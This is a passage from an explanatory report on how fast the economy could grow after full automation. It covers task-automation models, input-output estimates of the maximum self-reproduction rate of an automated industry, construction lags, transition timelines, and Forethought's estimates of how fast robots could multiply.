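The slow simulation also has a surprising long-run result. If people gradually stop being needed but never quite disappear from production, growth per person eventually settles at

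long-run growth = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the feedback from output to ideas and back. With Φ at 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent, the result is 19 percent a year. The economy approaches that rate so slowly that people alive today would hardly notice. A small error in Φ would change the destination completely: at 0.90 the rate is 9 percent, and above 1 growth explodes.

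Whether a small core of human work survives forever matters little to growth in this century if automation continues at its past pace, though it matters a great deal in the long run. Jones and Tonetti also ran a case in which machines can never do the last 3 percent of tasks, so growth finally drops to half a percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. In another case, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In the slow simulation, all these paths look the same for about 75 years.

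### How fast machines could take over the rest

The formula for free tasks also gives a growth rate. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, and investment keeps the automated tasks well supplied, output per worker grows by about x / (1 − σ) a year, plus any gains from people getting better at their own tasks. If x is at its historical rate of 1.7 percent and σ is 0.3, automation adds about 2.4 percent a year.

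Growth of 30 percent a year would require machines to take over about 17 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. People did 19 percent of tasks in 2023 by the ChatGPT measure, and after a decade at that pace they would do 3 percent. The required pace ranges from 23 percent a year if σ is zero to 12 percent if σ is 0.5. All these rates are far above the historical rate, so anyone who forecasts explosive growth has to explain why automation would become roughly ten times faster.

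Bayesian Investor offers such an explanation. Earlier automation needed a new machine for each kind of task, but what modern AI learns on one task carries over to others. That change is too recent to show up in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023. The author expects that by about 2030 AI will exceed human productivity at every task that growth requires, and that by 2040 the economy will grow at least 30 percent a year. AI's rapid progress on benchmarks, including the length of the tasks it can complete, supports the argument for cognitive work. For physical work, the author mostly assumes that the same pattern will hold.

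Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the broader criticism that nothing about the model is particular to AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks together, although firms would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model has one stock of ideas for the whole economy, so it cannot show AI speeding up AI research in particular. It also assigns each task to either a person or a machine, although many people now work on tasks together with AI.

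Some of these objections are stronger than others. Firms had reasons to try to remove bottlenecks in the past too, and the historical automation rate already includes the results. AI that helps people with the tasks they keep would raise growth directly, but not explosively. If human improvement rose from 0.5 to 3 percent a year, growth would rise by 2.5 percentage points. The missing feedback within AI research is more serious, because it could raise the automation rate itself, and data from before 2023 are little help in estimating how strong it would be. Coey admits that "it takes a model to beat a model" and does not put numbers on any of these changes.

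Binder objects on different grounds. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The 20-fold figure is the table's entry for a σ of zero, so it holds even if no task can replace another. This is a good objection to the examples in which automating all cognitive work adds less than 20 percent to GDP. It is not a good objection to the simulations, where workers already move to wherever they are most useful and growth is slow because machines take over tasks slowly.

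Binder's argument also depends on people changing jobs quickly. At one doubling a year, output grows 20-fold in a little over four years, about the length of an electrician's apprenticeship. Former accountants could learn many of the tasks machines cannot do in that time, but probably not all of them, and the early doublings would come before most had finished training. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by the time there are no more workers to move into them. That is a guess about technology, though an economy 20 times larger would have far more resources to spend on automating them.

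### Physical work as the last weak link

If Moravec's paradox continues to hold, the tasks left to people will be mostly physical. The economist Pascual Restrepo has instead modelled a case in which AGI can do any human task given enough computing power. In his model, a task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires ever more of that task or ever more valuable units of it. As computing power grows, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

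Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changed one assumption so that physical tasks take far more computing to automate than cognitive ones. In his numerical example, replacing an hour of human work takes 10^14 computing operations if the work is cognitive and 10^21 if it is physical. Computing power starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows by 22 percent a year. At that rate, machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. If computing could never replace people in some essential physical task, workers would keep a fixed share of income permanently.

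The 80-year gap depends on the numbers Bara chose. If computing power doubled every year, the waits would be about 3 and 27 years. His estimate of the computing power needed for physical work also looks high. Erdil and Besiroglu put the human brain at 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour, and Bara assumes an hour of physical work takes almost 300 times that. But his example has a workforce of only about 500,000 people, and replacing a larger one would take longer.

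The physical work in Bara's example is also less of a bottleneck than it appears. He sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work to one, so more of either can always make up for a shortage of the other. After machines take over the cognitive work, output grows half as fast as computing power, or about 10 percent a year, even though people still do all the physical work. Physical tasks protect wages without stopping growth. If the elasticity were 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti's March version, automating the cognitive half would multiply output by 2.7 at most, and further growth would require robots or people who are better at physical work.

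A task that machines cannot do may limit one kind of growth but not another. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, including running a kindergarten classroom, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. A shortage of kindergarten teachers would raise their pay and hold back GDP, since parents would still want what only teachers could provide, but it would not slow down a steelworks. Binder makes this point about doctors, lawyers and babysitters, whose work he considers irrelevant to how fast an automated industry can expand. A shortage of electricians would slow that expansion, because a new factory cannot run until someone has wired it. For physical output, the weak links are the tasks of building, installing and repairing the machines themselves.

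## How fast could a fully automated industry reproduce itself?

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated US industry could double its output about every 14 months with 2017 production methods and plants running as they would in an emergency. This is its maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest growth an economy can sustain if it reinvests all its output. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

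The speed depends on how much machinery it takes to make more machinery, as in the Y = AK model. Input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from the others, contain most of the data needed to calculate this.

### One industry

Imagine an automated industry that makes a single good and uses it both as machinery and as raw material. The industry has 70 units of machinery and makes 100 units a year. Of those, 50 go back in as raw material, and 5.6 replace the 8 percent of machinery that wears out each year. The remaining 44.4 units become new machinery, so the stock of 70 grows at a rate of 0.63 a year. In general,

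g = (1 − a − δk) / k

where a is the material that each unit of output uses up, k is the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, and δ is depreciation. In the example a is 0.5, k is 0.7 and δ is 0.08. Like Binder's rates, this one is continuous, so the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.63, or 1.1 years.

This is the Y = AK model again, with saving at 100 percent. The only addition is a, which accounts for the goods that industries use up in making other goods, and which GDP excludes. After subtracting the materials used up, each unit of capital produces 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, units a year. Depreciation of 0.08 reduces this to 0.63.

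### What the accounts record

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau now asks businesses every five years what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the answers to build tables. This takes years, so the latest detailed tables are for 2017.

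With many industries, a table of numbers replaces each term in the formula:

- M records materials. One entry gives the dollars of steel that a carmaker uses up per dollar of cars.
- B records capital. One entry gives the dollars of machine tools that a carmaker owns per dollar of yearly output.
- D records replacement. One entry gives the dollars of machine tools that a carmaker must buy each year, per dollar of output, because old ones wear out.

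The first table comes directly from the input-output accounts. For the other two, Binder combines official figures on each industry's capital with a breakdown into about 60 kinds of asset, such as trucks, computers and warehouses. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year and structures only 2 to 4 percent, so industries with a lot of machinery must replace much more of their capital each year than power companies do. Private accounts leave out roads, water systems and public power stations, which factories depend on. Adding them raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

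### Why the answer is an eigenvalue

An economy with several industries also has to make its goods in the right proportions. Suppose a steel mill and a machine shop have 150 identical machines between them. In the mill, two machines together produce one ton of steel a year. In the shop, each machine builds two new machines a year, using half a ton of steel for each. A tenth of all the machines wear out every year, so the first 15 new ones are replacements.

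| Machines in the mill | Machines in the shop | New machines a year | Growth of the stock | What runs short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 90 | 50% | Steel |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 57% | Nothing |
| 110 | 40 | 80 | 43% | Room in the shop |

The best split leaves no spare steel and no idle machines. If the owners keep to it as they expand, steel output, machine output and the stock of machines all grow at the same rate, which economists call balanced growth. Under any other split, one good runs short and the shortage limits growth.

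The full calculation looks for the same kind of split among hundreds of industries. Let x be the list of their outputs. In balanced growth, each industry's output has to cover materials, replacement and new capital:

x = Mx + Dx + gBx

This has the same form as the single industry, where 1 = a + δk + gk. Rearranging gives

(I − M − D)^(−1) B x = (1/g) x

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The matrix on the left works out how much total production, including production by suppliers, it takes to provide every industry's capital. When it multiplies the right mix of outputs, the result is the same mix scaled by a single number. Mathematicians call such a mix an eigenvector and the number its eigenvalue, so the growth rate is 1 divided by the eigenvalue. A large matrix has many eigenvalues. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, only one of them goes with a mix in which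 every industry produces a positive amount, and it gives the fastest growth that all the industries can keep up together.

### Waiting for factories

So far every new machine has started work the moment it was finished. In practice there is a construction lag, the time between committing materials to a factory or machine and getting output from it. Suppose capital would grow at a rate b if there were no lag, and that the lag is τ years. The capital that starts work today then comes from the output of τ years ago:

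growth of K at time t = b × K(t − τ)

If K grows at a steady rate g, the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ) when it committed those materials. The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

g = b × e^(−gτ)

With b at 0.8, a lag of half a year lowers the growth rate g to about 0.59 and lengthens the doubling time to 14 months, from 10 without a lag. A one-year lag lowers g to 0.49 and a two-year lag to 0.38. Lags slow growth more when it is fast, because the economy expands further during the wait. They also reduce the benefit of better machines. Doubling b to 1.6 raises g by 65 percent if the lag is half a year, but by only 44 percent if it is two years.

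The full model gives almost the same results as this formula. With emergency running and no lags, Binder gets a rate of 0.79, and a half-year lag on all capital cuts it to 0.58. His preferred lags are six months for structures and one month for equipment. Materials arrive throughout a building project, so the average lag is about half the construction time, and a six-month lag corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories now take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Even with lags of two years for structures and six months for equipment, the rate would be 0.46. Construction delays alone would rule out very fast growth only if they were much longer than today's.

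### The result for the United States

The main calculation covers 398 of the 402 industries in the 2017 tables. Binder adds two more, one that builds robot bodies and one that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces about four full-time employees. To estimate the computing needed, he assumes the same 10^15 operations a second per brain as Erdil and Besiroglu, taking the figure from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, can then do the mental work of about 130 workers, partly because it also runs around the clock. Together, the robots and computing cost less than $11,000 per manual worker.

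The other important choice is how many hours plants run. In one survey, the Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, with no limit on working hours but normal stops for maintenance. At the theoretical maximum, every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between the emergency level and this maximum.

| Growth rate per year | Today's running hours | Emergency running | 168 hours a week |
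|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Adding robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Adding costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Adding construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with everything added | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

The right-hand column is less reliable than the others. It allows no time for repairs or for equipment to cool. Construction sites, which work about 40 hours a week today, would have to run four times as long with the same equipment. The calculation also assumes that machines wear out at the same yearly rate no matter how hard they run. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by about 9 percentage points in that column and by 2.5 points with emergency running.

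Robots and computing might also cost far more than Binder assumes. If both cost ten times as much, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 before accounting for depletion and lags. If depletion and lags then reduce the rate by the same proportion as in the table, it falls to about 0.34, which means doubling every two years. In his essay, Binder calls the effect of a tenfold cost increase insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with a 42 percent drop.

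Binder later estimated that robots and computing at his central prices replace a worker for roughly 8 percent of the current wage. In the tenfold case, machine labour would cost about 80 percent of the wage, only a little less than human labour. Full automation "at a competitive cost" would therefore give a doubling time nearer two years than one, because a one-year doubling requires machine labour that costs a small fraction of a wage.

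Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD countries to see whether the United States is unusual, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable, the rates run from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with a mean of 0.54. The US figure is also 0.54 in these tables, compared with 0.61 in the detailed ones. So the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to American industry. But these are mostly rich countries with similar methods and accounts, and a flaw in the approach would affect all of them.

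### Why a one-good model gives a lower rate

Reinvestment explains much of the gap between Binder's figures and the earlier Y = AK example, which assumed 3 units of capital per unit of output. The economy in that example grew by 1.7 percent a year when it saved 20 percent of its output and by 28 percent when it saved all of it. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital, because extra factories would have no workers to run them. Binder argues that automation removes this reason for investing so little. By his figures, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

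The rest of the gap comes from how much capital production needs. If depreciation is 8 percent, a growth rate of 0.61 requires about 1.45 units of capital per unit of output after materials, less than half the 3 units in the example. National capital includes houses, shops and hospitals, which don't help to make steel and aren't part of the fastest-growing mix of industries. In that mix, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of output, construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. A one-good model omits this shift because it assumes that every unit of output needs the same amount of capital.

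These rates therefore describe an economy that makes almost nothing except more industry. Today's economy is far from this, and people would not want it to stop making everything else.

### Production designed for robots

The calculation so far assumes that robots copy the methods of 2017, in plants with offices, car parks and drivers' cabs. Binder expects considerably faster growth once methods change. His later calculations put the maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or one doubling every four to eight months, still without any new technology.

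The simplest change is to stop paying for things that firms need only because they employ people, such as office buildings, payroll departments and staff lunches. If those are removed and construction is as fast as in the best current projects, the rate reaches 0.88 a year, a doubling time of nine and a half months. Binder has more confidence in this step than in the others, which is understandable because a firm without staff plainly doesn't need these things.

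Equipment would also become cheaper and less durable. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would be a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all its life. It makes more sense to spend less on each machine and get more machines sooner, up to the point where replacing them more often outweighs the benefit. Binder's upper estimates of how much cheaper and less durable each kind of equipment could become came from Anthropic's AI model Claude, and no measurements support them.

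The third change reverses a decades-long trend of manufacturers giving each worker more machinery because workers are expensive. When labour costs almost nothing, a steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery is a better investment than one with five workers and a lot of machinery. US tables show that the maximum rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Binder found 97 goods he could compare across at least some of the older tables, and had a computer choose the cheapest method for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. The rate is 1.12 if he includes only the goods he could compare most reliably and leaves out offices. With all 97 goods, better management and less durable equipment, it is between 1.69 and 1.84.

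The evidence is weaker for higher growth rates. A separate estimate of how far modern firms would replace machinery with labour extrapolates from studies of small wage changes to a fall of more than 90 percent. Binder also did not recalculate the cost of depletion for the new mix of methods. If machine labour is that cheap, a doubling time somewhat under a year seems a fair reading of this work, but four months would require several uncertain gains to happen together.

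### Robots that pay for themselves

In 2025 the research group Forethought reached a similar figure with two much shorter calculations. One starts from US manufacturing in 2022, which produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of its physical capital. At that rate, factories take about two years to produce their own value. Forethought lengthens this time to allow for slow construction and the cost of replacing human labour, and shortens it to allow for night-time running and better management by AI, arriving at about a year or less. The two-year figure leaves out compounding and depreciation. Including both, with depreciation at 8 percent a year, gives a growth rate of 0.40 a year and a doubling time of 1.7 years before the adjustments.

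The other calculation starts from a humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that makes it, because owners spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double in one year, each year's production would have to cover the whole cost of the new factories. For this reason, Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years, then halves it on the assumption that human planning and design make up half the cost of a robot and that AI could do them almost for free.

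A payback time in dollars equals a doubling time only if mines, steelworks and power stations expand just as quickly without raising their prices. Input-output tables include those suppliers, so Binder's method is stronger here. Forethought gives the robot calculation less weight than the factory one, which it credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting. The agreement on one year is therefore only modest extra evidence. Forethought calls its work a rough research note, and its appendix ends with a looser estimate that the real-world doubling time would initially be a few years.

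It adds that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. Those industries were small then and could draw machines, materials and workers from a much larger economy, which an industrial system doubling as a whole could not do.

Forethought expects growth to accelerate from there. If robots cost half as much to make, they can multiply twice as fast. Lacking good data on robots, Forethought looked at how quickly costs have fallen in other industries and judged that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. For the economy as a whole, the figure is about three. Starting from a one-year doubling time, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. At that pace, an unlimited number of doublings would fit within six years, so the pattern has to break at some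 point. For an idea of the limit, Forethought looks to biology, where rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days.

Binder's historical tables raise a problem for this argument. US manufacturers became far more productive after 1947, but the maximum rate with free labour fell by more than half, because most of the progress saved labour by using more machinery. Saving labour barely helps an economy where labour is already almost free. Growth would accelerate only if research reduced the capital needed to produce things. Firms would have much stronger reasons to pursue this than in the past, but past cost curves are a poor guide to how well they would succeed. Forethought adds that factories or infrastructure might not get cheaper as fast as robots do, which would slow overall growth.

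### How much depends on the assumptions

None of this work estimates the chance of full automation. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder about the series, remarked that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder mostly accepts it. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he writes that forecasts of slow growth amount to a prediction that full automation will not happen, and that this prediction may be correct. His calculation mainly requires the automation of manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities.

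Assuming fixed production methods probably makes the estimate too low overall, since firms would find substitutes for whatever became expensive and would gain from producing on a larger scale. But Part 1's capital figures cover only equipment and structures, and factories also need stocks of materials and half-finished goods. If the single industry above had to hold six weeks of output in stock, its growth rate would fall from 0.63 to about 0.54. Binder's later version adds time for transport and production, uses a separate construction lag for each industry, and gets 0.68, close to the 0.63 from a simpler model with two lags.

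Measuring everything in dollars need not distort the estimated growth rate. Suppose the price of steel doubles and nothing physical changes. A steelworks then has half as much capital per dollar of output, but every other industry needs twice as many dollars of steel, and the two effects on the growth rate cancel out. They do not cancel out when the recorded capital did not produce the recorded output. Ireland's rate in the OECD comparison is 1.14, a doubling in about seven months, because multinational companies book profits there that they earn with factories elsewhere. Binder rightly discards the figure, but milder distortions of the same kind would be harder to spot.

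The broad categories in the capital data are a more serious weakness. The tables distinguish 398 industries by what they buy, but the capital figures cover only about 70 groups, so the model gives each industry its group's average. In the model, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment has the same capital per dollar of output as a maker of lawnmowers. The model also treats the economy as closed, so a domestic industry of the same type has to make the parts that the United States imports, as if it already knew how.

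A specialised input that needs unusually expensive equipment would slow growth only a little if it were a small part of the total, but one that takes a long time to expand could slow it much more. Suppose that 1 percent of an economy's capital consists of a machine that takes five years to deliver and has no substitute. The economy would have to start building those machines when it was about a nineteenth of the size it would reach by the time they were delivered. This would reduce a growth rate of 0.70 to about 0.59, as large a cut as all of Binder's construction lags combined. If the machines made up 5 percent of capital, the rate would fall to 0.47.

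Binder excludes today's waiting times from his lags because he attributes them to queues rather than building time. For example, customers wait years for a large power transformer, but making one takes about three months. Excluding queues is right in balanced growth, where the capacity to make transformers expands along with everything else. It is less safe for inputs such as the most advanced chips, where the delay may come from building the specialised plants and the tools that go into them.

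## How long would the change from today's economy take?

Today's economy could not grow at the maximum rate immediately, because it makes too little of what expansion requires. Machinery, for instance, is only about 1 percent of output. If Americans halved their consumption tomorrow, restaurants and cinemas would lose business, but machine-tool factories could not make many more lathes than before. Because of this shortage, Binder expects the first doubling of electricity output to take about four years and later doublings to take much less time.

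### Seeding an automated sector

A simple model gives a rough idea of the delay. Investors set up a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at the maximum rate g. The rest of the economy, with a GDP of Y, stays the same size and sends the sector a share i of GDP each year:

change in K = gK + iY

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

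K(t) = (iY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the sector produces as much as the rest of the economy. That takes capital of kY, where k is the capital needed per unit of yearly output. Setting K(t) equal to kY and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/i)

Private investment in the United States is about 18 percent of GDP, and about 13 percent of GDP goes into physical capital such as structures, equipment and housing. Binder takes 13 percent as a rough upper limit on i, since most of the rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services that an automated factory can't use. The table sets k at 3, roughly the ratio for the whole US economy.

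| Share of GDP diverted | Time to double output if g is 0.6 | If g is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 15 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 22.7 years |

The length of the transition depends more on the growth rate than on the diverted share. At the faster growth rate, cutting that share to a tenth adds less than four years, because the sector soon produces far more capital than it receives.

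Even in the quickest case, total output grows by only 6 percent in the first year, followed by 10, 17 and 26 percent in the next three. Growth passes 30 percent, the threshold for explosive growth, only in the fifth year, although the automated sector could grow by 82 percent a year from its own output alone.

The fastest-growing mix of industries needs only about half as much capital per unit of output, which would shorten the model's estimate from 4.5 years to 3.4. But diverting the full 13 percent would leave nothing to replace the old economy's worn-out houses and machines. The model also treats all investment as interchangeable, although money moved out of housebuilding can't buy machine tools that haven't been made yet.

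### Rebuilding 71 industries

Binder's fuller model avoids that last problem by tracking 71 industries separately. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows. A hypothetical planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to build more, after setting aside enough output to supply materials, replace worn-out capital and maintain today's level of consumption.

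Machinery and metals can double within months because they start small, so the rest of the economy can easily supply what they need. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which Binder uses as a measure of the whole economy, grow slowest because energy is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital.

Energy output is a conservative measure of growth. With no growth in consumption and no construction lags, the planner invests more than 60 percent of output by the second year. Consumption is still about four-fifths of the original GDP but now makes up only 40 percent of output, so output must have doubled. By the fourth year, investment approaches 90 percent of output, which implies that GDP is several times its starting level at today's prices, while energy output has only quadrupled.

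| Years until energy output reaches | Today's running hours, free labour | Today's hours, with robot and computing costs | Emergency running, with robot and computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The third doubling takes between 1.1 and 1.5 years, close to the doubling time at the maximum growth rate, so the transition is nearly complete by then. Robots and computing add little to the length of the transition. The number of hours factories run affects it far more, partly because existing steelworks and machine shops can produce more from the first day if they run around the clock. But people would have to work most of the extra shifts at first, because there would be hardly any robots.

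These times also assume that new factories start work immediately. Binder considers construction lags averaging 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic. With emergency running, these lags lengthen the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four.

Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would not speed up the change much. The United States has about $50 trillion of these assets. When Binder let the planner scrap some of them, this shortened the change by a few months at most, even with an unrealistically high share of the materials recovered. People are still using most of these assets, and a house contains little that would help to build a factory. Forethought expects existing capital to speed up the early production of robots. This is compatible with Binder's result, because a car plant could switch to making robots fairly quickly, but that would not build power stations.

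### Why the planner's goal hardly matters

According to the turnpike theorem, the planner's goal makes little difference to the result if the target date is far enough away. This applies even to a goal such as making as many shoes as possible, which would seem to favor building shoe factories over steelworks.

The economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named the theorem in 1958. In a passage quoted in *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* (2014), they compared growth at the maximum rate to "a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads". On a long journey, it is faster to drive out of your way to reach the motorway, stay on it for most of the distance and leave near the end. Similarly, the shoe planner should first expand machinery, metals and construction, let them multiply for some years, and only then build shoe factories, because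 by then there will be far more capacity to build them.

The theorem doesn't apply to short journeys. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) illustrates that when the start and destination are close together, the best route goes directly between them. A government that wanted as many drones or houses as possible within two years would build those straight away and leave general expansion until later. The theorem also describes the best plan, which competing investors would not necessarily follow.

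### How much people reinvest

The table below shows the combined effect of saving and construction lags in the 71-industry model, with emergency running. Each cell gives the years until energy output doubles and then quadruples. Consumption never falls below today's level, so actual saving can be lower than the stated share in the early years.

| Share of output saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
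|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then more than 10 |

Binder's summary figure of four to five years for the first doubling comes from the middle of this table. Saving more than about 70 percent brings no gain, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. Low saving delays the second doubling more than the first. Without lags, cutting saving from above 70 percent to 30 percent makes the first doubling take about 60 percent longer and doubles the time needed for the second.

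Binder describes 30 percent as roughly today's gross saving rate. That seems high for the United States, where private investment is 18 percent of GDP. The 20 percent saving case is probably closest to present behaviour, and in that case the first doubling takes just under six years, not counting any lags.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's estimate with Rose Hadshar, said in a comment on Forethought's post that their one-year doubling assumes all output is reinvested. If people kept consuming 80 percent of output, he said, doublings would take five times as long. The slowdown could be larger, because some of what people save must go to replacing worn-out machines. In the previous section's single-industry example, saving a fifth of output instead of all of it cuts the growth rate by a factor of ten, from 0.63 to about 0.06 (0.2 × 0.71 − 0.08).

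Economists often estimate saving with a rule that goes back to Frank Ramsey, who asked in the 1920s how much a nation ought to save. Applied to an automated economy, it gives

growth rate = (g − ρ) / η

where g is again the maximum rate. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait. The other term, η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, and if η is 2, it is worth half as much to someone twice as rich.

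In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one set of values for ρ and η gives the long-run growth rate of 0.32 a year mentioned earlier, compared with 0.59 under full reinvestment. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, and the average in a survey of more than 200 economists was 1.35. With that average and a discount rate (ρ) near zero, growth would be about 0.44 a year and the economy would double in 1.6 years. With an η of 2, growth would be 0.30 and doubling would take 2.3 years. If people discounted the future by 10 percent a year because they feared a catastrophe, the average η would give growth of 0.36.

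Binder doubts that this rule, or any other, can predict saving in such an unfamiliar economy. Competition between countries could push saving up. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces more than twice as much after two years. The sacrifice need not be long, either, because in Binder's simulations countries that save 60 to 80 percent of output overtake low savers in consumption within a few years.

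### People working under AI direction

Growth could speed up before robots are ready. Davidson and Hadshar describe an earlier stage in which AI has automated thinking but people still do the physical work, wearing cameras and microphones so that AI can advise them from moment to moment. AI would also redesign factory processes and coordinate large projects. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, from three sources:

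| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | The top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People whose desk jobs AI has taken over move into physical work |

These multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to 10. The estimate is generous at each step. "Best" means three standard deviations above the mean, or about one worker in 700, and AI would have to bring the average worker up to that level. Some of the most productive firms are ahead because they have better staff or equipment, so multiplying the gains for workers and firms partly double-counts the same advantage. Davidson and Hadshar recognise part of the problem elsewhere in their note, where they estimate how fast robots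 could multiply. There they call a sixfold gain from workers and firms together "aggressive" and use a factor of two to four.

More workers would also have to share the same factories. In the production function from the start of this report, with capital's share at one third, doubling both the number of workers and their skill therefore multiplies output by 2.5 rather than 4. A threefold gain from better management brings the total to about 7.6 times. If the gains in skill and management are instead 1.6 and 1.7 times, the low end of the studies that Davidson and Hadshar cite, the total is 3.7 times.

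Energy is a tighter limit, because even a well-run steelworks needs a great deal of heat and electricity for each ton of steel. In Binder's model, even a fully automated economy with emergency running and no construction lags takes almost five years to raise energy output eightfold. Human workers seem unlikely to raise all physical output tenfold sooner than that, unless most of the extra output used very little energy. A large gain is more plausible in work limited by skill and organisation, such as construction or repairs.

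The policy researcher David Manheim argues that the estimate may be too low, because the best workers can be many times better than the average. Davidson and Hadshar cite one study in which workers three standard deviations above the norm produced 25 times as much value as the median. A gap that large could well exist among salespeople or engineers, but it is less plausible among assembly-line workers, who can't work faster than the line moves.

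Even without a tenfold gain, this stage could shorten the changeover. People could work the night shifts that emergency running requires until there were enough robots to take over. In Binder's model, emergency running shortens the first doubling by almost two years. Binder also thinks factories might employ more people during the boom.

### Markets, missing robots and trade

A planner who knows what every industry will need can order machine tools years ahead, but firms in a market would have to work this out from prices and guesses about one another's plans. Binder expects investors to outbid each other for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. High prices would draw idle factories back into production, but each dollar of investment would buy less. In the seeding model, doubling machinery prices has the same effect as halving the share of GDP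 diverted, and raises the estimate from 4.5 years to 5.6.

Binder's model also starts with mature technology, with finished designs for robots that can do every job and builders who already know how to put up automated factories quickly. In reality, the early factories would take longer to build, and some investors would wait to see whether they worked. But much of the rebuilding might happen before full automation arrives. If the automated sector in the seeding model began with capital worth a tenth of a year's GDP, it would match the rest of the economy after 3.9 years instead of 4.5. With capital worth half a year's GDP, it would take 2.5 years. Binder mentions both the delays and the head start but does not estimate either. The head start could easily have the larger effect if automation spreads gradually, though some of the growth would then have come before the period his model covers.

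Finally, the model fixes net exports at their present level, so the United States has to build the extra machinery itself. A single country that automated first could import machine tools and grow faster for a while, as long as its suppliers had spare capacity. If every industrial country tried this at once, they would compete for the same machines. Countries that already make a lot of steel and machinery, such as China, would have less rebuilding to do. Binder found no reliable data for China, but in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion* he guessed that China's maximum growth rate would be somewhat higher than America's, because its production relies more on labour and less on capital.

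## How soon could capable robots be built in large numbers?

If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. Nobody knows when robots will become that capable. Today they do a few simple jobs well in places prepared for them but often fail elsewhere. Binder expects the first doubling to take four or five years, and any wait for better robots would add to that.

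### Repeating one task

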